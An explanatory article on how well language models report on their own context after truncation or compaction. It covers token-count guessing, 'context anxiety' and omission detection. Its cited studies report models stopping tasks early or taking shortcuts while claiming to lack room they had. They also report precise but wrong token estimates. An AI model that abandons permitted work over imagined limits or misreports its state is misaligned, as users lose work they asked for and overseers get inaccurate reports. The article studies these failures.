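# How reliably language models report on their own context, including text that has been cut or summarised

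## What is a model's context, and what can a model know once part of it is gone?

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text to follow it. Its *context* is all the text available to it when it writes a reply, including the developer's instructions, the user's messages, the model's own earlier replies and the contents of any files it has opened. Anything else it draws on comes from training, which ended before the conversation began. The context holds all of a short conversation but often only part of a long one, because the software around the model makes room by deleting older text or replacing it with a summary. People still ask the model what it did earlier, whether anything is missing and how sure it is. Its answers are *self-reports*, statements that a model makes about itself, and here about its own context. How reliable they are depends first on what text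 the model still has.

### Tokens, windows and agents

Models read and write text in *tokens*, each often a short word or part of a word. A model's *context window* is the maximum number of tokens its context can hold. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a guide for developers using its Claude models, counts the model's reply as well as its input toward this limit. The flagship Claude models hold up to a million tokens, about three copies of *Moby-Dick* according to Anthropic's *Parametric memory and context*.

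That is ample for a conversation. An *agent*, a model that works on a task over many steps by calling tools, uses it up faster. The tools run commands, open files or search the web, and their results go into the context. The *harness* is the software that runs the agent and decides what its context contains. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model instructions, a list of tools and the user's request. The model replies with either a final answer or a request to use a tool. If it requests a tool, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the end of the text and sends the whole text again. A single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

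*Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks Codex to fix an error in a Python file. On the first call, the model requests the file. On the second, with the file in its context, it finds the fault on line 42 and requests a patch. On the third, it requests a test run. The long test output pushes the context past the harness's limit, so the harness has to drop something before a fourth call. Dropping the test output would remove the details of what failed, while dropping the remark about line 42 may leave the model unable to tell that it had already settled on a fix.

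### What passes from one call to the next

A model has nothing from earlier calls except what the harness sends again. The Messages API, through which developers send text to Claude, is stateless, and Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* gives the basic rule that the developer sends the full history every time. Bolin explains that Codex works the same way, partly so that OpenAI can serve customers whose data it may not keep. Anthropic also has a beta option that keeps a conversation on its servers for a few minutes, so that the developer needs to send only the new messages. The model still works from the text that reaches it, whichever computer stores the conversation.

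*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) collected about 350,000 model calls from 43 developers' everyday use of Codex and of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. At the median call, the model took in about 119,000 tokens it had already processed and 875 new ones, and wrote 214.

Since the harness supplies the record, it can also change it. A developer can put replies into the history that Claude never wrote and, with some models, can write the opening words of the next reply (a *prefill*). The user label doesn't reliably show who wrote a message either. *TraceDance* (2026) found that people had written 74.8% of the user-labelled messages in real Claude Code sessions, but only 30.8% in sessions from OpenClaw, another agent harness. The harness had generated the rest, such as reminders and scheduled prompts.

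### What happens when a session outgrows the window

Earendil's *How Compaction Works in Pi* (2026), a guide to the open-source coding harness Pi, describes how a session grows with each turn until the model's provider rejects a request as too long. Harnesses try to shorten the context before that happens. Inspect's *Compaction*, which covers the UK AI Security Institute's toolkit for testing models, gives a default threshold of 90% of the context window. Developers also have reason to shorten the context early because models tend to do worse as it grows, even well within the window.

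The crudest remedy is *truncation*, which deletes part of the context, usually the oldest, without replacing it. Anthropic notes that chat interfaces can manage their context window this way, on a "first in, first out" basis.

*Compaction* replaces earlier context with something shorter, by any method. A light form masks old tool output. Under the default settings in Anthropic's *Context editing*, masking starts once the input passes 100,000 tokens. It replaces the oldest tool results with placeholder text and keeps the three most recent. The model's requests for the cleared results also stay, so the context still shows that the model opened a file, but not what the file contained. The developer's copy of the history remains complete.

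*Mechanical compaction* goes further, using fixed rules to keep, shorten or drop entries by type and position. In *Wait...what was I doing?*, Woolford and Suzuki (2026) compare two such programs for Pi. Their own, transparent-compact-pi, keeps every user message and all the agent's visible prose word for word and in order, shortens each tool call to a signature, and drops tool outputs and the agent's reasoning. The other, pi-vcc, keeps a shortened version of the user's first request and only the most recent stretch of the agent's prose, under headings. Neither program calls a model, so the same history always produces the same shortened record.

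With a *summary*, a model rewrites the earlier context in fewer words. By default, Pi keeps roughly the last 20,000 tokens unchanged and sends everything older to a model in a separate request, asking it to summarise the goal, the progress and the key decisions. Woolford and Suzuki report that the summarising model does not see the agent's reasoning. A decision that appears only in that reasoning may therefore never get into the summary. The version that Anthropic supplies for developers to run on their own machines shrinks a history of nearly 100,000 tokens to 2,000 or 3,000, then replaces the whole conversation with the summary, as one message labelled as coming from the model.

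The model's provider can also shorten the context. According to Anthropic's *Compaction overview*, Claude writes a summary on Anthropic's servers when the developer asks for one or when the input reaches a set size, and recent turns can stay word for word. OpenAI instead returns an encrypted item that it does not intend people to read. Bolin writes that the item preserves the model's "latent understanding" of the conversation. To find out what the item preserved, a developer has to question the model and rely on its self-report.

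Suppose a user gives an agent the rule "never deploy on Fridays" partway through a session, or the agent reads the rule in a project file. Either way, the rule is old by the time the harness cuts or summarises part of the context.

| Method | Rule in a user message | Rule in a file the agent read |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation | gone | gone |
| Masking of old tool output | kept word for word | gone, with a placeholder |
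| transparent-compact-pi | kept word for word | gone, with a statement that tool outputs are missing |
| pi-vcc | gone, unless it was in the part of the first request that stays | gone |
| Model-written summary | up to the summariser | up to the summariser |
| OpenAI's encrypted item | outsiders cannot tell | outsiders cannot tell |

Many products combine methods. Tirmazi and colleagues classify Codex and Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, as using only summaries, and Claude Code and OpenCode as also trimming tool results. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, found that seven compact the context when it reaches a size threshold. One of the seven, Hermes, ends the session at that point and keeps the whole old transcript.

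A long session is summarised repeatedly. Each new summary usually starts from the last one, so it can lose more detail but can't recover what is already gone. A harness could go back to the full record every time, but Tirmazi and colleagues calculate that turning 800,000 tokens of history into a 100,000-token summary with Claude Fable 5 takes about 26 minutes and costs about $13. The harness would have to do this again for every question.

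### How often it happens

The best public count comes from TraceLab's *How many context compactions does a coding session undergo?*, which extends the data of Zhu and colleagues. Of 8,058 coding sessions, 8.8% had at least one compaction, with rates of 4.4% in Claude Code and 17.4% in Codex. (The original paper reported 9.7% of 4,265 sessions and attributed the gap between the products to Codex's shorter context.) Sessions with any compaction had 3.5 on average, and the top 1% in Codex had 37 or more. 79.2% of compactions came in the middle of the agent's work, right after a tool result and with no new message from the user.

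The figure of one session in eleven probably understates how often context is cut in long tasks. The median session in the original data consisted of a single request and lasted about five minutes, so most sessions never came near the limit. The count also includes only drops of at least 64,000 tokens that began near the session's peak and did not quickly reverse. Smaller cuts are common. In Codex, the context had shrunk at 31% of the steps that began with a user message, nearly always by less than 64,000 tokens. Token counts do not show which text was removed. The developers were also from the researchers' own circle, and other people may use agents differently.

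### Five things to ask a model about a shortened context

A user or developer can ask a model several questions after compaction, and a model that answers one well may still answer another badly.

- Is anything missing? A placeholder can give this away, and so can a reply to a message that is no longer there.
- How much is missing? The answer is an amount, in tokens, messages or hours of work. It goes with the simpler matter of how long the present context is.
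- What was it? Here the model has to supply content, such as the Friday rule.
- Which words are the model's own? The label on a message does not settle this, since a harness can place a summary, or a developer a prefill, in the model's turn.
- How certain are the claims that remain? A line such as "the tests pass" may go back to a test run, a guess or a remark by the user. To treat such a line as one's own finding when it came from somewhere else is a *source error*.

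The last of these can go wrong even when no fact has disappeared. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a record that merges "H sent a question" with "a model inferred H's motive". The prose may read fluently, but nobody can tell which part was observed and which was inferred.

### Two histories, one summary

However good a model is, it cannot use its shortened context to recover a detail that left no trace there. Suppose a user writes "never deploy on Fridays" during a session, and the session is later shortened to "The release build passes its tests. Next step: deploy." Suppose also that the same session without that message would be shortened to the same text. If the user then asks whether there was any rule about when to deploy, the model receives the same text in both cases and cannot recover the difference from it, as Chai, Wang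 and colleagues (2026) point out in *KVMEM*.

Models choose their words partly at random, so two runs may well give different answers, but the probability of each answer is the same whichever history lies behind the summary. If the model says "yes, there was a rule" with probability *p*, it is right with probability *p* after H1 and 1 − *p* after H2. When the two histories are equally likely, its average accuracy is (*p* + 1 − *p*)/2, which is one half. *Correct Now, Insufficient Later* (2026) proves more generally that no reader of the shortened text can average better than one half on such a pair, whether or not it answers partly at random. The same limit applies to any statement of confidence that the model adds.

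Real sessions with and without such a rule are not equally common, which makes self-reports look more accurate than they are. If one session in ten contains the rule, a model that always answers "no" is right 90% of the time but wrong in every session that had the rule. A test therefore has to include both kinds of session and score them separately, or it may measure only how well the model guesses what sessions are usually like.

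A competent summariser might have kept the Friday rule, and then C(H1) and C(H2) would differ, but the same problem would arise for some other fact. A history with *n* independent yes-or-no facts can take 2ⁿ forms, and *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* shows that a record needs at least *n* bits for all of those facts to be recovered exactly. With a smaller record, at least two histories must share a summary. *You don't need long context* (2026) makes the same point with coin tosses. An agent that must be able to report the result of any earlier toss will eventually fail if its summaries have a fixed maximum length. The summariser can choose which facts to lose, but it has to choose before anyone knows what later steps will need.

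Another reply, that the model might keep some inner trace of the deleted text, fails in the ordinary case. The older messages were still in view when the model first processed the recent ones, and may have affected its internal calculations. Providers store those calculations to save money, but can reuse them only while everything earlier in the text stays exactly the same. After compaction, as Earendil points out, the system must compute even the retained turns afresh, and any trace is lost. Chai and colleagues built KVMEM to keep the stored calculations and bring back the relevant ones, and OpenAI's encrypted item may carry more than a written summary would. Neither refutes the argument, which applies to everything the model receives, readable or not. But ordinarily the model has no *privileged access* to the missing text, meaning no information about it that an outside reader of the same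 context would lack. At most it may be good at guessing what a model like itself would have done.

Tirmazi and colleagues measured the loss in a working product. They put 15,000 web addresses, about 500,000 tokens, into the context of Claude Opus 4.8 and had Anthropic's service compact it. They stated in their instructions that the only later questions would be whether a given address was on the list. Then they asked 200 such questions, half of them about addresses on the list. Over three runs, the model got 50.5%, 53.5% and 55.5% wrong, no better than guessing. With the full list still in its context, it got 2% wrong.

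The theoretical limit explains only part of the failure. Each summary was about 14,000 bits, or fewer than 2,000 characters. By the bound that Tirmazi and colleagues use, even the best possible record of that size would lead to errors on about a quarter of the questions. The rest of the errors arose because the model wrote a short, general description of the list, although a window that had just held half a million tokens of addresses had room for a much longer record. The experiment covers one model and one kind of question, and prose is poorly suited to recording exactly which items are on a long list.

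In all three summaries, the model had also written that it could not store the whole list and that many later answers would be wrong. It gave the size of the list as more than 8,000 addresses in one summary and tens of thousands in another. In a later call, a model using those summaries could therefore report correctly that something was missing and roughly how much, but could identify almost none of it.

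### What gets round the limit

The argument fails if anything makes the two inputs differ. The admission in those summaries served as a *compaction notice*, text that tells the model that its earlier context was compacted, and sometimes what was removed and where to find it. Pi puts a one-sentence notice before every summary. From that notice, a model can tell a shortened session from a complete one, but not H1 from H2, because the wording is the same after both. A notice that lists the kinds of text removed narrows the possibilities, but only one that mentions deployment rules would answer the user's question.

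A model can learn more from traces in the surviving text. Suppose the agent read the Friday rule in a file and then wrote, "It is Friday, so I will prepare the release and leave it for Monday." If the harness clears the file but keeps that sentence, the model can infer that there was a rule and roughly what it was, as could anyone else reading the text. This inference can be wrong, since the agent might have waited for some other reason. It also depends heavily on the compaction method. Transparent-compact-pi would keep the sentence exactly, while a summary might reduce it to "release prepared".

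The most reliable remedy for lost context is to fetch new evidence. Most harnesses store the full transcript even when the model no longer receives it, and a *recovery tool* lets the agent search it. Pi's default has no such tool. The one in pi-vcc returns old entries unchanged, while the one in transparent-compact-pi has a second agent search the session file and return selected findings with their sources. A search for "deploy" would give different results after H1 and H2, and the model could then base different answers on those results.

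*AGIBenchmark* (2026), a set of tests for agents, shows why an agent should check rather than guess even when nothing is missing from its context. In one task, an agent requests a change and gets an ambiguous reply. The task has two versions with the same observations up to that point, but the change went through in only one of them. An agent that retries without checking makes the change twice if it had gone through, and one that declares the job finished leaves it undone if it hadn't. An agent that checks the actual state first succeeds in both versions.

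However, an agent has to decide to check, and a shortened context may give it no reason to. After H1, the summary "Next step: deploy" reads as a complete instruction. Woolford and Suzuki observe that an agent that doesn't know what was removed has little reason to look for it, so a recovery tool is much less useful without a notice, or some trace in the text, to prompt its use.

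## Do models know how long their context is and how much room is left?

To save its progress before the harness shortens its context, an agent has to know how close it is to the limit, which depends on the context's current length and the size of the window. The harness has both numbers. Anthropic's API, for example, reports how many tokens each request used, and developers can look up the window size. The model usually gets neither number and has to guess the length from the text itself. It has even less evidence of the window size, which can differ between products that use the same model. In mid-2026, Anthropic listed Claude Opus 4.8 with a million-token window on its own API and a 200,000-token window on Microsoft's Foundry platform.

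### Guessing the length of a prompt

Shao, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested these guesses in *Context Language Models*, which studies agents that edit their own context as if it were a file. Such an agent has to notice when its context is getting long. The researchers gave three models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the same 50 inputs of varying length, asked each model how many tokens its context held, and compared the answers with the provider's count.

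GPT-5.4 came closest to the true prompt length, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 tended to guess too low. On longer inputs, the models often gave the same few figures, such as 6,200, 9,800 or 10,400 tokens. Shao and colleagues suspect that these figures repeat token counts in the training data. A user who asks only once could mistake "9,800" for a measurement, because they can't see that the model gives the same number for prompts of other lengths.

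In a second part of the test, the researchers placed a true token count a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way through the input. The later the count came, the more the estimates improved. This makes sense if the model starts from that count and estimates only the tokens after it.

Guesses of around 10,000 tokens are at the low end of the context lengths that matter for agents. The median call in Zhu and colleagues' coding sessions was about twelve times as long, and models' errors may well be different at that length.

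### Giving up for lack of room

A wrong guess about how much room is left does more harm when the model acts on it. The term *context anxiety* comes from Cognition's *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025), which describes adapting the coding agent Devin to a new model. The term refers to behaviour in which a model reports that it is short of room, or stops early, when it has plenty left.

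Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context*, measured this with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so the researchers knew how long a full answer had to be. Seven disks take 127 moves and twelve take 4,095. They gave six models 30 puzzles at each of nine sizes, from two disks to twelve, asked for every move in writing, and got 1,585 usable answers.

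To separate giving up from getting the puzzle wrong, they had another model check each *reasoning trace* (the text a model writes before its answer) for statements that the full answer would be too long to write out. They attributed a failure to anxiety if the model gave up with such a statement, and to lack of ability if it tried and got the moves wrong.

| Model | Share of failures put down to anxiety | Average accuracy |
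|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 73.4% | 68% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.3% | 64% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 41.6% | 66% |
| o4-mini | 19.7% | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.7% | 72% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.1% | 61% |

How often the worry appeared in a model's failures was a poor guide to the model's ability. Gemini 2.5 Flash solved the fewest puzzles but showed the worry in the smallest share of its failures. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model that led Cognition to coin the term, also had a small share. The smaller shares are uncertain because the detection method was rough. In a sample of 50 traces that three people also labelled, it flagged 21.2% of those the people cleared and missed 20.0% of those they flagged. The people agreed with one another only moderately.

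Some of the worry was also justified. Igbinedion and colleagues estimate that Claude models use about 25 tokens per move, so a twelve-disk answer needs about 102,000 tokens. Each Claude reply was limited to 64,000, so a Claude model that said it couldn't fit the answer was right. Going by the paper's accuracy figures, about a third of Claude Sonnet 3.7's failures were at twelve disks. The other models need about 53,000 tokens for the same answer, close to the limit of 60,000 for DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking.

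The worry was plainly misplaced on smaller puzzles. It appeared in the output for 63% of the seven-disk puzzles given to GPT-OSS-20B, a small OpenAI model that the researchers used in a later experiment, even though the solution takes only about 1,700 tokens.

In the Tower of Hanoi, answers with the worry were correct less often, by 15.3 percentage points after adjusting for the model and the size of the puzzle. When they were correct, they were about 2,300 tokens (54%) longer. In a second task, finding the shortest path through a grid with obstacles, answers with the worry were again less accurate, but the correct ones were shorter.

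### Does a wrong estimate make a model give up?

Igbinedion and colleagues argue that a model overestimates how many tokens the task will take, concludes that it can't finish, and stops. As evidence, they compare estimated and actual token counts. Estimates were about 24% too high when the model had voiced worry about not being able to finish, and 19% too low when it had not.

However, they collected the estimates after the answers, by giving each model its own finished solution and asking it to count the tokens, leaving out the reasoning. The models were therefore counting text already in front of them, but the argument depends on a forecast made while the model was deciding whether to go on.

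Giving up could instead cause the overestimate. A model that gives up may write a shortened answer, and if its guesses cluster around a few familiar figures, as Shao and colleagues found, they will be too high for short texts and too low for long ones. Losing track of a hard puzzle could also cause both the worry and the bad count. A better test would be to ask the model for its estimate before it starts, or to change what it is led to believe about its limit and see whether it gives up more often.

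In the study's last experiment, the researchers changed the worry itself by *fine-tuning* GPT-OSS-20B (training it further) on reasoning traces that led to correct answers and contained no sign of the worry. The training puzzles had even numbers of disks and the test puzzles had odd numbers.

| Test puzzle | Worry before | Worry after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 disks | 5% | 2% | 96.7% | 96.7% |
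| 5 disks | 28% | 12% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| 7 disks | 63% | 34% | 3.3% | 6.7% |

The worry fell by about half, but accuracy barely improved. With 30 puzzles per size, the model solved two more at five disks and one more at seven. For this model, the worry was therefore rarely the only thing preventing a correct answer.

Leaving the worried traces out of the training made a difference. A second copy, trained on all the correct traces, fell to 46.7% at five disks. On the smallest grids in the path-finding task, which neither copy had seen in training, the first copy rose from 3.3% to 30.0% and the second reached 23.3%, so most of the first copy's gain came from training on correct reasoning of any kind.

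### What changes when the model is told its budget

Cognition came closer to testing the cause, though it published no figures. In Devin, Claude Sonnet 4.5 took shortcuts or left tasks unfinished when it seemed to believe that its window was nearly full, even with plenty of room left. An instruction at the start of the prompt wasn't enough to prevent this, and Cognition had to repeat it at the end. The behaviour stopped when Cognition switched on a test version of the million-token window but still ended each session at 200,000 tokens. The usable room stayed the same and only the apparent window grew, which suggests that the model's behaviour depended on how large it believed its window was.

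Cognition also found that Sonnet 4.5 consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left, while giving very precise figures. This is odd because Sonnet 4.5 is one of the few models that are told the true number. Anthropic says its API automatically states the total window in the system prompt (the developer's instructions at the start of the context). After each tool call, it adds an update, such as 35,000 of 200,000 tokens used and 165,000 left. Cognition doesn't mention these updates. Either they didn't reach the model in Devin, or the model's statements didn't match them.

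The direction of the error also differs from the one Shao and colleagues measured. A model that underestimates the length of its context, as Sonnet 4.6 did in their test, should overestimate how much room is left, but Sonnet 4.5 underestimated it. A developer therefore can't correct a model's estimates by always adding or subtracting a fixed share.

Anthropic introduced the automatic counts so that models wouldn't have to guess how much context was left. An earlier version of its documentation compares a model without them to a contestant in "a cooking show without a clock". An accurate count doesn't determine what the model should do as the number falls, and in 2025 Anthropic also suggested a prompt for these models that included the line "do not stop tasks early due to token budget concerns". In June 2026, Anthropic still listed Sonnet 4.6 among the models that receive the counts, but its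 current documentation names only Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 and doesn't explain the change.

Shortening the context through compaction did not stop Sonnet 4.5 from wrapping up early either, according to Anthropic's account of its work on long-running coding agents. Compaction should have helped if the behaviour depended on the context's actual length. Instead, the engineers had to clear the context completely and start a fresh agent with a handoff note. Opus 4.5 mostly did not wrap up early, so the engineers went back to one continuous session with automatic compaction. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* uses the episode as an example of how assumptions built into a harness become outdated as models improve.

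For newer models, a developer can use Anthropic's *Task budgets*, a feature still in beta, to set how many tokens the model may use on one request from the user, including its reasoning, its tool calls and their results. The model then sees a running countdown. The budget is advisory, and the model may exceed it to finish an action.

This number tracks how much of the token budget is left, not how much room is left in the context window. In Anthropic's worked example, an agent with a budget of 100,000 tokens makes three calls. The countdown subtracts only what is new in each call and ends at about 81,000. Compaction frees space in the window but doesn't restore any of the budget, so afterwards the model can have a nearly empty context and very few tokens left in its budget.

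The countdown can also be wrong. Anthropic's servers carry the count over when they do the compaction, but if the developer's own harness does it, the servers have no record of how many tokens the agent used on the removed text. The countdown then restarts from the full total unless the harness passes on the remaining amount. Relying on the countdown, the model would then report the wrong remaining amount, and its context may contain no sign of the mistake.

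### Knowing when the context has become a hindrance

Models do worse as their context grows, a decline developers call *context rot*. This is partly because an early mistake or a list of failed searches stays in the context, and the model tends to return to it. If a model could tell when this was happening, it could decide when to compact its context, instead of the harness doing so at a fixed number of tokens.

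Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* with seven open-weight models, which anyone can download. Four solved competition maths problems and three answered hard questions by searching for documents. Each model had a tool that replaced its history with a summary the model wrote. In the full method, the harness also paused the model at intervals and prompted it to work through a short rubric before deciding whether to compact its history.

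The search rubric makes four checks:

- The last step is complete, and the model is not in the middle of a thought.
- Three to five facts would be enough to carry on.
- The model has learned something new since the last compaction.
- The model is not stuck, which the rubric defines as at least three of the last four searches having turned up nothing new.

The model has to support each "yes" with a quotation from its context, or the answer counts as "no". It compacts only if all four conditions hold.

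Li and colleagues removed the rubric for one model of each kind and let it decide alone.

| When compaction happens | Search (GLM-4.7-Flash) | Maths (Qwen3-4B) |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 36.6% | 38.9% |
| At fixed intervals | 41.5% | 41.4% |
| When the model chooses, without the rubric | 41.0% | 40.9% |
| When the model chooses, with the rubric | 46.4% | 45.5% |

Without the rubric, letting the model choose when to call the tool worked no better than a fixed schedule. Some models called it at unhelpful moments and others rarely called it. With the rubric, accuracy rose by about five points in both cases.

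Li and colleagues conclude that models can't reliably tell when their context is "rotting" unless something prompts them, and that the rubric solves this problem. The first claim fits the results, but the second goes too far. The rubric's questions are about things any careful reader could find in the text, such as whether the last search returned a new address, and none are about whether the context is doing harm.

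The two rubrics give opposite advice about being stuck, perhaps the clearest symptom of context rot. A stuck search agent must not compact, but a stuck maths model should if it can name its next step. The researchers worked out in advance what suits each task, so the model only has to check whether the conditions hold.

It is also unclear how much of the gain came from timing. The search rubric makes the model list the essential facts with quotations before it summarises, and the maths version puts special emphasis on keeping a final answer once there is one. Both could improve summaries whenever the model compacts. The reported settings also seem to conflict with the results. According to the paper's appendix, the harness forces a compaction at 30% of the window regardless of the rubric. For GLM-4.7-Flash that is 38,400 tokens, but the rubric can't trigger a compaction until 40,000, so the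 forced compaction should always come first. Yet the paper reports that models using the rubric usually compacted before the 30% mark, and in one example a different model didn't compact until 118,600 tokens, about 60% of its window.

That example does show how old material can hold an agent back. The question was which band a certain musician had formed, and the answer was Whitesnake. On a fixed schedule, the agent compacted four times, and each summary repeated the list of musicians the agent had already ruled out. It kept trying famous names from that list until it ran out of searches. With the rubric, the agent compacted once, after 40 searches. The summary kept the clues but not the list, and the agent soon tried David Coverdale, the right musician. Li and colleagues picked this case because their method succeeded, so it isn't evidence of how often this happens.

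Better judgement about when to compact could improve accuracy further. When the maths model compacted on a fixed schedule, its answer changed from wrong to right 1,486 times and from right to wrong 1,009 times. Li and colleagues then simulated a policy that skipped compaction whenever the current answer was correct. Accuracy rose to 52.9%, compared with 45.5% using the rubric. The simulation relied on the correct answers, which a working agent would not have.

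Stronger models may need less help. Li and colleagues did not test any of the leading closed models, which they say may detect context rot without a rubric. Shao and colleagues compared two sizes of Qwen model on coding tasks with a limit of 32,000 tokens, where the models could edit their context at any time. The smaller model made no edits in half of the tasks, and its context typically peaked at 30,200 tokens. The larger model edited nearly twice as often, and its context typically peaked at 17,600 tokens.

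Training also helps. Shao and colleagues rewarded a small Qwen model for correct answers, with a bonus for reaching them with less computation, and its accuracy on a search test rose from 28.8% to 42.5%. The agent in *Self-Sum* (2026) learned when to summarise and what to keep, and did better than agents that followed fixed rules. It summarised only occasionally, at natural breaks in the task.

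## Can models notice that something is missing?

A model that misjudges the length of its context might still notice a gap in it. In the easiest version of this task, the model gets both the complete text and a shortened copy, and only has to compare them. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) was the first systematic test of this kind, and even the best models of the time made many mistakes on it.

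### Comparing a text with a shortened copy

The benchmark has 4,302 tasks of three kinds:

- Poems of 100 to 1,000 lines. The prompt presents the shortened copy as a student's recitation and asks which lines the student missed.
- Lists of numbers in rising, falling or random order.
- Pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code, with 10 to 200 changed lines each.

The researchers deleted about a tenth of the lines or numbers, and the model had to list exactly which ones were missing. The average task was only about 5,000 tokens long.

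Suppose the original is 117, 121, 125, 129, 133, 137 and the copy is 117, 125, 129, 137. The missing numbers are 121 and 133. A model that answers "121, 129" has one hit, one false alarm and one miss. The benchmark uses the F1 score, which is 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses), so this answer scores 2/4, or 50%. A model that copied out a whole poem would name every missing line but score only about 18%, because nine-tenths of its answer would be false alarms.

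| Model | Poems | Numbers | Pull requests | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 87.3% | 95.4% | 30.9% | 71.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, with reasoning | 72.7% | 96.0% | 40.0% | 69.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.3% | 57.5% | 36.2% | 49.3% |
| GPT-4o | 38.4% | 48.1% | 39.4% | 42.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 38.7% | 29.5% | 23.1% | 30.4% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 4.9% | 21.9% | 17.3% | 14.7% |

Mixtral would have scored higher on the poems if it had copied them out in full. But it had a perfect score on texts of similar length in the "needle in a haystack" test, in which a model has to find one out-of-place sentence in a long text. Letting Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 3.7 reason before answering raised their scores by only 7.9% on average and took about 8,000 extra tokens, which is more than the task itself contained.

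### Why gaps are hard to find

To check that the difficulty lay in absence, Fu and colleagues tested three models on insertions instead, adding lines from *Harry Potter* to poems and pull requests about as often as they had deleted lines before. The models scored about 99.5% on the poems and at least 86.2% on the pull requests. Their scores on deletions were 56.9% lower on average. Some of that difference probably comes from the choice of insertions, since a line from *Harry Potter* stands out in code even if the model doesn't compare the two versions.

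Models also did worse when fewer lines were missing. The researchers suggest that heavy deletion tends to remove neighbouring lines together, which lets a model copy out a continuous passage. But the scoring also gives higher marks for the same answer when more is missing. Copying out the whole original earns 18% when a tenth of it is missing and 67% when half is.

The most useful result was that models scored higher when the gaps were marked. When the researchers put the words "missing line" in angle brackets wherever they had deleted text, Claude Sonnet 3.7's score rose from 66.9% to 83.3%, GPT-4.1-mini's from 35.5% to 52.1% and Llama 4 Maverick's from 40.2% to 62.1%. A row of ten underscores helped somewhat less. Across both markers and all three models, scores rose by 35.7% on average, or about 16 percentage points.

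Fu and colleagues attribute these results to how models use *attention*. To produce each token, a model compares its current position with the tokens before it and draws most heavily on the ones that match best. A placeholder gives the model a token to match where deleted text would leave none.

The placeholder experiment fits this explanation, but it fits others too. A placeholder shows where each gap is, so the model can look up which line belongs between two neighbours instead of comparing two long texts. That would make the task easier for a person too. The deleted lines are still in the original, where attention can reach them, and the hard part may be confirming that a line appears nowhere in the copy. Even with placeholders, GPT-4.1-mini scored barely half marks, so unmarked gaps were not its only problem. Fu and colleagues call their explanation an initial hypothesis, and they did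 not examine attention inside the models. A sharper test would put some placeholders where nothing is missing, or tell the model how many lines are gone but not where.

Under any of these explanations, the practical lesson is that a harness that removes text can leave a placeholder at the exact location of each cut, using only a few tokens.

### Where the benchmark stands

In June 2026, AbsenceBench's official page, *Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*, still listed only the 2025 models, with a top score of 71.2%. Nobody appears to have published scores for the leading models of 2026, so the table above is a poor guide to current models.

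Agents that can run code may not need to find omissions by reading alone. Wizwand's *Omission Detection on AbsenceBench (val)*, a page that collects benchmark results, lists a May 2026 entry for Claude Sonnet 3.5, an older model, in a pipeline that used code. It scored 98.6% on poems and 100% on numbers, but only 44.7% on pull requests. However, a program needs both versions of a text to compare them, and after compaction the agent's context contains only the shortened one.

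### Checking a document without a complete copy

Medical notes are an in-between case, where the reader has the source material but no complete version of the document. Some doctors use AI "scribes" that draft a note from a consultation. A common safeguard is an *LLM judge*, another model that compares the draft with the transcript and points out errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such judges catch missing facts.

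They built 500 pairs of notes that differed in a single fact. In 298 pairs the flawed note lacked a fact that the transcript established, and in the other 202 it contained an added or altered fact. They ran eight versions of a judge on 495 of the pairs. The versions differed in whether the prompt asked about missing information, whether the judge gave a verdict or a score, and whether it answered once or eight times.

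The researchers first measured how often a judge rated a flawed note below the same note without the flaw, counting ties as half. Guessing would give 50%. The eight versions scored 79% to 94% when the flaw was an added or altered fact, but only 50% to 63% when it was a missing fact.

In real use, the judge has no twin to compare with and must decide about one note at a time. None of the eight versions could reliably tell a note with a missing fact from a complete one. Two versions flagged 40% and 42% of the notes with a missing fact, but they also flagged 32% of the complete notes. The best of the versions that gave scores flagged 8.3% of the flawed notes and 6.5% of the complete ones.

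Omissions were harder to detect when some mention of the missing fact remained. The best judge ranked the pair correctly 69% of the time when every trace of the fact was gone, but only 53% when the note restated it elsewhere. For example, an examination finding might be missing from its proper place while the diagnosis still refers to it. A summary could hide a loss in the same way by mentioning a decision without its conditions.

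Changing the wording, taking more votes and using software to rewrite the prompt did not make the judges usable. One judge already in commercial use had the line "omissions are NOT errors" in its prompt. Deleting that line did not help, and explicitly telling the judge to report omissions raised its success rate on pairs to only 56%.

The researchers did get better results when they had a model list the facts in the transcript without seeing the note, and then check the note for each one. This replaced the general question "Is anything missing?" with specific ones such as "Does the note record the clindamycin allergy?"

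| Method | Notes with a missing fact that it flagged | Complete notes that it flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary judge that gave scores | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Separate steps for listing and checking | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| One prompt that asks for both | 36.9% | 6.2% |

A doctor who co-wrote the paper reviewed ten notes on which the step-by-step method and the best ordinary judge disagreed. The doctor sided with the step-by-step method every time, without knowing which method had produced which verdict. Both methods still missed most of the omissions.

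The ordinary judges also worked under tight limits, with no reasoning and at most 1,024 tokens per answer. On a smaller set of pairs, the single prompt that asks for both steps produced the correct ranking 55% of the time under those limits and 67% with room to reason. Part of the gain therefore came from giving the model space to write out its list. A judge from the Gemini family, which could not run without reasoning, did better on single notes, catching about 20% of the omissions with a false alarm rate below 4%. Like the other judges, it was much worse at detecting missing facts than added or altered ones.

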